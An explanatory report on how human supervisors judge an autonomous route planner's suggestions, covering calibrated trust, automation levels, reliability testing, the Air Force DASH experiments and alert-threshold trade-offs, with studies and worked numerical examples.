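# Supervising an autonomous route planner: when to accept its suggestions and how to measure calibrated trust

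## The supervisor, the planning agent and what calibrated trust means

An autonomous route planner is a software agent that tracks a vehicle or convoy along its route, looks for threats ahead and proposes changes of plan. A human supervisor, who is responsible for the mission, can accept each proposal, reject it, or check it against other information first. Military researchers have studied this arrangement mostly in simulators, with convoys and uncrewed vehicles. Pilots face the same problem when they receive flight plans from a computer.

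The planner takes work off a supervisor who may also have to watch cameras, answer messages and keep track of several vehicles. It also makes mistakes, and the supervisor seldom has the time or information to rework every route. A supervisor who follows every suggestion will eventually follow a bad one, and one who ignores them all gains nothing from the planner. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call the aim calibrated trust. This means trust that matches what the planner can do, so that the supervisor accepts its right suggestions and rejects its wrong ones. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, warn testers of American military systems against trying to maximize trust, since that leads to over-trust. They add that vendors generally have an interest in maximum trust, which testers should not share.

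### One decision from start to finish

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a simulated convoy. The participant rides in a crewed ground vehicle and supervises an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. All three vehicles follow a route fixed in advance, and a planner called RoboLeader manages the convoy's movements.

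An icon appears on the map over a stretch of road ahead, marking a possible threat or an obstacle such as dense fog or heavy traffic. Messages from command arrive in a text window, and one of them may confirm the hazard or report that it has cleared. As the convoy approaches, RoboLeader suggests a detour, which the map shows as a dashed line beside the solid line of the original route. The participant has 15 seconds to click an acknowledgement. If the time runs out, the convoy stays on the original route, but every participant acknowledged in time. After the click, the simulation pauses until the participant accepts or rejects the detour. The 15-second limit therefore didn't apply to the decision, and participants were under less time pressure than they would be with a real convoy, which would keep moving.

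To check a suggestion, the participant has to compare the icon on the map with the messages from command. A new message arrives about every 30 seconds and some are for other units, which makes checking harder. In each half-hour mission, the participant also answers 18 questions from command and watches the camera pictures for hostile figures near the convoy. RoboLeader makes six suggestions per mission, two of which are wrong.

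In this experiment, the messages from command determined the right answer. A supervisor in the field has less certain evidence, starting with the sensor data. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with the help of a detector. The researchers told them that it searched each photograph for contrasts typical of a human figure. Depending on the group, the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Even the most accurate version was wrong about one photograph in ten, and it answered only "present" or "absent", so participants couldn't tell from its answers which ones were wrong.

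Reports also go out of date. In one version of RoboLeader, the message included the age of the information behind the suggestion, for example one, four or six hours. An ambush reported six hours ago may be gone or may still be there, and the supervisor cannot tell which from the report's age alone.

The state of the alternative route also matters. In the first of their two experiments, Wright and colleagues told participants only that the detour was at least as safe as the original road. In the second, the map used icons to mark possible hazards on both. Supervisors in the field may have neither the assurance nor the icons, and a road without icons may be safe or just unchecked.

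Finally, the planner and the supervisor may be working towards different goals, or the supervisor's goal may have changed since someone set up the planner. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the example of a car navigation system that proposes a faster way to work. Arriving late is a problem on the morning of an important meeting but hardly matters on the day before a long weekend, so the right answer to the suggestion can differ even when the traffic and the route are identical.

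### Advice, consent and veto

How much authority the designers give the planner determines what happens when the supervisor does not answer in time. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Its best-known part is a ten-level scale. At the lowest level, people do everything without help, and at the highest, the computer decides and acts on its own and ignores the human.

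Levels 4 to 6 of the scale cover most of what a supervised route planner does. At level 4, the system suggests one course of action, and the human carries it out or does something else. At level 5, the system carries out its suggestion once the human consents. At level 6, the system announces what it will do and then acts unless the human vetoes the action within a fixed time.

RoboLeader works at level 5, where the planner needs the supervisor's consent, so the convoy stays on its old route if the supervisor doesn't respond. At level 6, the planner would need only the absence of a veto, so the convoy would take the detour. An overloaded supervisor who misses the deadline can therefore cause the convoy to miss a detour it needed at level 5, or to take one the supervisor should have vetoed at level 6.

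The model also separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and designers can automate each to a different level. A planner can detect threats with no human involvement and still need consent before it changes the route. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the scale predicts how people will perform with a given system, so it is more useful for describing automation than for predicting performance.

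### The four outcomes

Whatever the arrangement, a suggestion is either right or wrong and the supervisor either accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The suggestion is right | The suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor accepts** | Correct acceptance: the convoy avoids a real threat | Wrong acceptance: the convoy makes a needless or harmful detour |
| **The supervisor rejects** | Wrong rejection: the convoy drives on towards the threat | Correct rejection: the convoy stays on a safe route |

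Checking does not need its own row because a supervisor who checks must still accept or reject the suggestion afterwards, with more information but less time.

In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called the two kinds of error misuse (over-reliance) and disuse (neglect or underuse). They used a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard to its effect on the people who work with it. Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse and disuse by their consequences. Misuse is relying on an aid when ignoring it would have been better, and disuse is failing to rely on it when relying on it would bring the larger gain or the smaller loss.

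Accidents and field studies provide examples of both over-trust and disuse. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had the time and the means to recognise that the tracks were not missiles, but that their training had taught them to trust the system. They also name many other contributing factors, so over-trust is only part of the explanation. Disuse causes fewer accidents, but it can forfeit the benefits of automation, as happened when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

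The same sort of person can make both errors. In the experiment with the camouflaged soldier, participants leaned towards misuse: their probability of answering wrongly was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, regardless of its overall reliability. In similar studies, participants saw the detector's answer only after giving their own, and at the end they chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. Spotting a soldier in a photograph shown for three quarters of a second differs greatly from choosing a route, so these percentages and probabilities should not be applied to convoys. The studies do show that a designer cannot assume in advance which error people will make.

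A single score for correct decisions can hide whether a supervisor judges the planner's suggestions or accepts them all. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three missions, and 12 of them were right. A participant who accepted everything without looking at the map would have decided correctly 12 times while catching none of the six errors. Of the 60 participants in the first experiment, eight accepted all six wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues count wrong acceptances as complacent behaviour. They concede, though, that earlier studies left open the possibility that some supervisors go along with the planner because they know they have too little information to overrule it, which would look the same as complacency to an observer.

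Supervisors outside the laboratory also get uneven feedback. A wrong rejection becomes obvious when the convoy meets the threat. But a convoy that takes a suggested detour arrives late and unharmed whether or not the detour was needed, so the supervisor may never learn whether accepting it was a mistake unless someone inspects the avoided road.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

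People often use "trust" to mean both what the supervisor feels about the planner and what the supervisor does with its suggestions. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition many later authors adopt, distinguishes the two. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person being helped has something to lose. If the planner were certain to be right, or if nothing depended on the route, the supervisor would not need to trust it.

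Reliance is the behaviour of following the planner or not. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a sequence taken from social psychology: beliefs about the planner shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. A supervisor may trust the planner but not use it because there is no time, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A supervisor may also distrust the planner but accept its detour because three other tasks are waiting.

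A supervisor's trust can rest on beliefs about the planner's performance (how often it has been right), its process (how it arrives at a route, and whether that method suits the situation) or its purpose (what its designers built it to do). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, a supervisor who knows only the planner's record has little basis for judging its suggestions when the convoy enters a type of terrain that the record does not cover.

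Other researchers define trust as an intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile this definition with trust as an attitude by proposing that a person weighs both the attitude and the perceived risk of managing without the machine. A driver may say she trusts her navigation system and still stay on her usual road because she expects that road to be fine.

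They therefore object to judging trust by attitude alone. A supervisor who knows exactly how good the planner is but underestimates his own map reading may accept a detour that he should have refused. The objection holds for route planning, where every suggestion competes with the route that the convoy is already on. Calibrated trust therefore depends on both the accuracy of the supervisor's opinion of the planner and the decisions he makes, and anyone who wants to measure it has to record both.

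### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three properties Lee and See use to describe how well trust fits a system. It is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is over-trust and can lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them is distrust and can lead to disuse.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between different levels of capability. Suppose a planner is right 90% of the time on open roads by day and 60% of the time in towns at night, and a supervisor treats it as about 75% reliable everywhere. If the convoy spends equal time in both settings, her trust is correct on average, but it is too low by day and too high at night. Her resolution is poor because her trust stays the same despite a large change in capability.

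Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A supervisor with high functional specificity might rely on the planner's travel times but doubt its threat reports. A supervisor with high temporal specificity trusts the planner less when a sensor fails or fog comes down and raises that trust again afterwards, instead of going by the planner's long-term record. Supervisors decide on one suggestion at a time, so trust that matches the planner's average reliability over a month does not help much in deciding whether to accept a particular detour.

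Whether trust matches capability is hard to measure. Wright and colleagues asked participants to rate twelve statements about trust from 1 to 7, for a total between 12 and 84. No total on that scale corresponds to a planner that is right two times out of three. Questionnaires can show that trust has risen or fallen, but judging whether it is at the right level requires looking at which suggestions supervisors accept and reject.

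### Base rates, signal detection and the worked convoy

Signal detection theory analyses decisions in which someone has to pick out a signal from noise. Applied to a supervisor, it separates two things that a simple error count combines: sensitivity (d′), which is how well the supervisor tells right suggestions from wrong ones, and bias (c), which is how far they lean towards accepting or rejecting regardless of the evidence. A supervisor whose bias shifts towards suspicion will reject more wrong suggestions, but also more right ones. Only better information, or better use of it, lets the supervisor reject more wrong suggestions without losing right ones. Researchers calculate both measures from counts of the four outcomes.

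The same distinction applies to the planner when it looks for threats. If designers lower its alert threshold, it will miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms. The share of alerts that are false also depends on the base rate, which is how often real threats occur. If threats are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, so the predictive value of an alert (the probability that a flagged threat is real) can be low. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse and trace many of them to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate.

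Experiments tend to make threats much more common than they may be on a real road. About half of the photographs in the soldier experiment contained a soldier, and two thirds of RoboLeader's suggestions were right. Researchers need enough events to measure in a session of an hour or two, but participants then get little practice with a planner whose alerts are mostly false.

The worked convoy, a hypothetical example with invented figures, illustrates these effects with numbers. The convoy's route is divided into segments, 5% of which hold a real threat. The planner suggests a detour around each segment it flags, and the example assumes that detours are safe. Compared with staying on the original route, a needless detour adds 20 minutes, and a detour that avoids a real threat saves the equivalent of 180 minutes.

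Measuring damage, injury and delay in "equivalent" minutes is a large simplification, and many commanders would refuse to do it for injuries. The fixed figures do make the trade-off visible, because a missed threat counts for nine times as many minutes as a wasted detour, while segments without a threat outnumber those with one by nineteen to one.

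## Finding out how often the planner is right, and under which conditions

A supervisor can match trust to a planner's reliability only if someone has measured that reliability. Testers must first decide what counts as a wrong suggestion, because a detour can be wrong in several ways.

The simplest error is a false alarm, where the planner proposes a detour around a threat that does not exist. The threat may also be real but the detour still worse than the original route, for instance because it crosses a bridge that cannot carry the vehicles. Sometimes the planner assesses most factors correctly but misses or misjudges one. Sometimes it optimizes for the wrong goal, such as saving time when the commander wanted the convoy to stay out of sight.

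A missed factor is especially hard to spot. In its 2025 DASH 2 experiment, the US Air Force tested software that matched weapons to targets. As an example of what went wrong, Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a plan might use an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. The weapon suits the target, so the plan looks sound to anyone who has not checked the weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds that such subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones. Major General Luke Cropsey, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, favours restricting such software at first to narrow tasks where operators still have a good idea of what the answer should look like.

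Each kind of error needs its own evidence. To find false alarms, testers have to know what was on the avoided road, which is easy in a simulator and difficult in the field. To find bad detours, they have to assess both routes, and to find wrong goals, they need the commander's priorities in writing before the test. They also need a rule for scoring suggestions when luck affects the outcome. If the planner avoids a reported ambush but the attackers left an hour earlier, the suggestion was reasonable but the detour was needless. Testers can score the suggestion once against the information available at the time and once against what was really there, as long as they state which score a published percentage uses.

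### Reliability by condition

The table gives invented results for a planner that made 200 suggestions in a test.

| Terrain and age of the threat report | Suggestions | Right | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, under one hour | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Open road, over four hours | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Town, under one hour | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Town, over four hours | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| **All** | **200** | **172** | **86%** |

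The planner's overall accuracy of 86% doesn't match its accuracy in any of the four conditions. It is high mainly because the testers ran 60% of the trials on open roads with fresh reports. Suppose a mission goes mostly through towns, with 40% of suggestions based on old reports in towns, 30% on fresh reports in towns, 20% on old reports on open roads and 10% on fresh reports on open roads. If the planner performs in each condition as it did in the test, it will be right about 65% of the time (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.95). A supervisor who expected it to be right 86% of the time would trust it far too much on that mission.

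Supervisors benefit most from accuracy figures that are split by conditions they can see when a suggestion arrives, such as terrain, the age of a report, and the state of the sensors if the display shows it. A split by some internal variable may help the developers, but supervisors can't see that variable and so can't use it to decide whether to accept a suggestion.

Each further split leaves fewer suggestions in each row. Adding sensor state (working or degraded), for example, would turn the four rows into eight. The bottom row already has only ten suggestions, and with four of them right, the 95% confidence interval for the planner's true reliability runs from about 12% to 74%. Testers should therefore run extra trials in rare, difficult conditions, then weight the results by the mix of conditions they expect on a mission instead of pooling them.

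### How much an error-free test proves

A planner that makes no errors in a short test may still have an error rate above zero. Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule: after n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, for n above 30.

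The rule comes from the probability of seeing no errors in n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the planner's true error rate is p and the trials are independent. The upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

Sixty trials without a mistake still allow an error rate of up to 5%, because a planner that is wrong once in twenty suggestions has a 4.6% chance of getting all sixty right. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 trials without a mistake. These counts apply to each condition separately, since trials on open roads are no evidence about towns. The trials also have to be independent, and sixty suggestions about the same roadblock are closer to one trial than to sixty.

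The limit is a cautious bound and should not be used as a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds, chosen to be conservative, may be counterproductive in later decision calculations. A commander who enters 5% as the planner's error rate may make supervisors spend time on checks that the evidence does not justify. A Bayesian estimate instead combines the test results with a prior, a starting assumption about the error rate. The choice of prior matters a good deal when there are no errors to count. If every error rate is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after 60 clean trials is 1.6%. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral assumption, it is 0.8%. The paper recommends basing the prior on what people already know, which for a route planner could include its record in similar terrain. It also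 recommends carrying the whole range of uncertainty into the decision.

### Checking stated confidence against outcomes

Splitting results by condition reveals only the differences testers thought to look for. Some planners also attach to each suggestion a probability that it is right, and testers can compare these probabilities with how often the suggestions turned out to be right.

Testers usually plot calibration in a reliability diagram. They group the suggestions into bands by stated confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%. For each band, they plot the share of suggestions that were right against the average confidence. If the planner is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, meaning that about 80% of the suggestions it marked 80% were right. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

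Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, summarise the gap between confidence and accuracy in one number, the average distance across bands, weighted by how many cases each band contains. They also use the Brier score, which needs no bands:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of suggestions, cᵢ is the confidence in suggestion i, and yᵢ is 1 if the suggestion was right and 0 if it was wrong. A suggestion with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better.)

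A planner's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing which suggestions to check. This would happen if the planner marked all 200 suggestions in the table 86%. If it instead marked each suggestion with the reliability of its condition (95%, 75%, 80% or 40%), its confidence would also be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would improve from 0.120 to 0.102.

The two planners differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right suggestions from wrong ones. Testers measure it by pairing each right suggestion with each wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right one had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The planner that always states 86% scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while the one that varies its confidence by condition scores 0.76.

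These measures also depend on the accuracy of the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used two test sets, one of which, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its original 50 tasks. Removing the faulty tasks markedly improved the measured calibration, because the key had marked confident, correct answers as wrong. A route planner will likewise look overconfident if judges wrongly mark its good detours as bad.

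### Planners built on language models

A planner built on a language model may give different answers to the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues measured this in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent, using software tools to attempt the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The researchers ran every task five times and, where the model allowed it, turned off the setting that adds randomness to its output.

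The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones, which often scored as well or better.

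Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning affected some models considerably. Most models coped well with simulated technical faults such as failed tool connections.

The calibration of self-assessments had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A language-model planner may therefore be right about as often as its average confidence implies but still give the supervisor little help in finding its bad suggestions.

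Neither test set involves planning a route, and the researchers used only one software framework for each, so the scores do not carry over to convoys. They also left out deliberate attacks, but an enemy might plant false reports. The method carries over more easily. Testers can run each route scenario several times, reword the orders and change the format of the threat reports. When they calculate the 3/n limit, they should count five runs of each of 60 scenarios as 60 trials, because repeated runs of one scenario are not independent.

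Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. This depends on the reviewer catching the failures, and some of the RoboLeader participants caught none.

### Why an update reopens the question

Test results apply only to the version of the planner that was tested. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that changing one algorithm in DASH 2 would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so a mistaken change could plausibly lower it by as much. An update can also shift errors without changing the overall percentage, for example from towns to open roads, where supervisors have learned to relax.

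A new version also resets the count of error-free trials. If the old version had completed 300 trials without an error, the upper limit on its error rate was 1%. If the developers then test the new version on 40 suggestions and find no errors, its upper limit is 7.5%. The old record still has some value as prior information, but how much depends on what the developers changed, which supervisors rarely know.

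One remedy is to keep a fixed set of scenarios, run each new version through it before release, and compare the results for each condition. Developers will gradually tune the planner to scenarios they know, so testers need fresh ones too. Rabanser and colleagues recommend test sets that generate new variations. They also recommend repeating tests over time even when nobody has changed the agent, because the databases and tools around it change. For a route planner, a new map supplier or a different format for threat reports would be reason enough to test again.

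### The DASH and MASH experiments

The Air Force's DASH series (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) has tested software that generates military plans. Most of the planning problems concern aircraft and weapons, but some resemble rerouting a convoy, such as finding new bases for aircraft whose own base is damaged. In DASH 2, according to Breaking Defense, the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. The Department of War said the software was about as accurate as people.

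DASH 3 followed in the autumn of 2025, with six company teams, one military software team, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), distributed by the US military's media arm, DVIDS, reports the service's initial results. The machines produced plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and people typically took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97% were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made.

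Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) includes context from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unfamiliar, unclassified data instead of their usual figures. The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted all the data and adjusted the spreadsheets so that its software could read them. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how experienced planners do on familiar work, and the 97% was achieved with carefully prepared inputs.

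The 97% figure is also the best tool's score. The Air Force published no comparable figure for the other tools and didn't say how many plans the percentage was based on. If the evaluators judged 100 plans and approved 97, the tool's true rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The highest score among several tools also tends to overstate that tool's true rate.

The published accounts also do not identify who judged whether the plans were viable. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated them, not what standard the evaluators applied, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

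Weather, the factor in Claude's example from DASH 2, got only a limited test. DVIDS says the simulation could not fully include it, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus, while SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes it as a key focus. Either way, the 97% is weak evidence about plans that depend on cloud or wind.

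Even at 97%, three plans in a hundred fail, and the Air Force has not published how many of those the operators rejected. For a supervisor, this is the most important omission. Operators who produced viable plans about half the time might have trouble recognising a subtly flawed one, although judging a plan may be easier than making one. DVIDS reports that operators' trust rose during the experiment, and one lieutenant described some outputs as "about 80% solutions". Without a record of which plans the operators accepted, nobody can tell whether the added trust was justified.

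In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the earlier experiments in a two-week event called MASH. One program identified possible actions against a target, a second matched weapons or other capabilities to those actions, and a third built the full plan. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each program were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only about 86% of the time.

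Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes a captain whose team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier. The operators also acted as expert evaluators, and developers sitting behind them changed the software in response. This is a sensible way to improve a tool, but the results from the two weeks combine different versions of it. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and the initial trends showed much faster decisions.

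The most recent DASH experiment was better designed to measure what the tools add. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, software tracked the crews' work in baseline runs and in runs with the companies' tools, and the researchers concluded that well-designed tools can free up an operator's attention. The article doesn't report what share of plans were viable in either kind of run, or how many flawed plans the crews accepted or rejected.

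## Setting the threshold for threat alerts

The planner combines sensor data and reports into a measure of how strongly the evidence points to a threat, and it raises an alert when that measure passes a threshold. Designers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the planner will then miss more threats. Only better sensors or software can reduce both kinds of error. According to *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), designers have generally preferred a low threshold, which produces many more false alarms than misses.

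### The predictive value of an alert

Suppose the designers of the planner in the convoy example can choose between two settings. Setting A detects 90% of threats and raises false alarms on 5% of safe segments. Setting B detects 70% of threats and raises false alarms on 1% of safe segments. Sensitivity (d′) is about 2.9 for both, so they are in effect two thresholds for the same detector.

A supervisor who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is that the threat is real. The detection rate doesn't answer this, because it gives the probability of an alert when there is a threat, and the supervisor needs the probability of a threat when there is an alert. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

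P(threat | alert) = P(alert | threat) × P(threat) / [P(alert | threat) × P(threat) + P(alert | no threat) × P(no threat)]

The top line is the share of all segments that hold a threat and trigger an alert. The bottom line is the share of all segments that trigger an alert for any reason. With threats on 5% of segments, the two settings give:

- Setting A: (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.0925 = 49%
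- Setting B: (0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.035 / 0.0445 = 79%

About half of A's alerts are false because safe segments far outnumber dangerous ones, even though A wrongly flags only one safe segment in twenty. The table shows average results over 1,000 segments.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Threats missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 47.5 | 9.5 |
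| Safe segments with no alert | 902.5 | 940.5 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 49% | 79% |
| Share of unflagged segments that are safe | 99.4% | 98.4% |

The base rate can greatly change the predictive value of an alert. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a detector that catches 80% of signals and raises false alarms on 40% of other events. When 40 in 100 events are signals, 57% of its alerts are real. On the route in the worked convoy example, where only 5% of segments hold a threat, fewer than 10% of its alerts would be real.

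### What each setting costs

A missed threat costs the convoy the equivalent of 180 minutes and a needless detour costs 20. Without a planner, the convoy would run into all 50 threats, at a cost of 9,000 minutes. If the supervisor follows every alert, the costs are:

- Setting A: 5 × 180 + 47.5 × 20 = 1,850 minutes
- Setting B: 15 × 180 + 9.5 × 20 = 2,890 minutes

A's errors do less harm overall, even though B classifies about 98% of segments correctly and A about 95%. B misses ten more threats than A, and a missed threat does more harm than a false alarm.

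This result also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of segments held a threat, the total loss would be 1,170 minutes with A and about 740 with B. The losses are equal at a base rate of about 2.2%, so a threshold that suits a road with many threats can be wrong for one with few.

Supervisors may not follow every alert, however. Following all of A's alerts saves 7,150 minutes compared with having no planner. If supervisors follow a share f of them, and skip real and false alerts equally often, the total is 9,000 − 7,150f minutes. This equals B's 2,890 minutes when f is about 0.85, so A is better only if supervisors follow more than about 85% of its alerts, assuming they follow all of B's. If they followed 90% of B's alerts, they would need to follow about 77% of A's for A to match B.

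Supervisors have good reason to follow a smaller share of A's alerts than of B's, since more of A's are false. Researchers have observed probability matching, in which the share of alerts people act on roughly equals the share that are real. A supervisor who did this would follow 49% of A's alerts and 79% of B's. The time lost would then be about 5,520 minutes for A and 4,190 for B, which reverses the ranking.

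These figures assume that the supervisor cannot tell which alerts are false. A supervisor who could tell would follow only the 45 real alerts from A, reducing its total to 900 minutes plus the time spent checking. The choice of threshold therefore depends partly on whether supervisors will have the time and information to check alerts.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

A supervisor responds to the absence of alerts as well as to alerts. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer uses "compliance" for acting when an alert sounds and "reliance" for relaxing and giving attention to other work when there is no alert. Reliance usually means following the planner in general, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's narrower sense.

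The distinction suggests that each type of error should weaken a different response. False alarms should make supervisors slower to act on alerts or make them ignore alerts, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses should make supervisors watch the road themselves, leaving less attention for everything else.

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) tested this in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. In the design Schuler describes, ten system failures occurred over ten missions. One group's aid added five false alarms and another's added five misses, so both aids were about 67% reliable. False alarms were associated with poorer detection of system failures, and misses with poorer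 performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two responses were relatively independent.

Wickens and colleagues repeated part of this work with an eye tracker. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups, each with a different alerting aid or none. Two of the aids were about 60% reliable. One produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other produced three misses and one false alarm. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, "busy" means a system failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target.

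| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges, busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Viewing time spent on the gauges, not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Ground targets found, not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

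Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges within four seconds of an alert, as quickly as those with the perfect aid. They also spent more time watching the gauges between alerts, and appeared to find fewer targets on the ground. Pilots who had experienced false alarms took 16 seconds to look. They responded about 18 seconds later than pilots with the perfect aid, but looking later accounted for only 11.5 seconds of the delay. Wickens and colleagues infer that the pilots spent the rest checking whether the alert was true.

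The results broadly fit Meyer's distinction, with one exception. Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms looked at the gauges almost as much as pilots with no aid, even though the aid flagged nearly all the failures. False alarms seemed to have weakened pilots' reliance on the aid's silence as well as their compliance with its alerts. The evidence is thin because each group had only about ten pilots, each pilot met only ten failures, and several of the differences in attention and target detection were not statistically significant.

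Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ran a larger test of this exception in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. After practice, each completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. Of the two unreliable aids, one flagged all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

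Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect aid. Students whose aid missed failures took 0.37 seconds, so misses did not reduce compliance. The misses led these students to watch the gauge closely, and they accepted the aid's silence for only 5% of the failures it missed. Students whose aid gave false alarms accepted 35% of those alarms.

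False alarms also made the students worse at following the target before any alert had sounded. They had no need to watch the gauge then, because their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both responses and harm overall performance more than misses do. They suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may reduce trust in the whole system.

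The experiment's unusually frequent alerts limit how far this conclusion applies to convoys. The aid prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of its 80 trials, so students could expect an alert within seconds almost every time, and looking at the gauge in advance was a reasonable way to prepare. On the worked convoy's route, setting A raises an alert on only about 9% of segments, so the supervisor has long quiet periods for other work.

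Other experiments gave conflicting results about which error is worse. Schuler reports that Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that student pilots watching for conflicts with other aircraft performed better with four false alarms for every miss than with equal numbers of each. In Colcombe's dissertation, however, higher false-alarm rates worsened performance on the other tasks.

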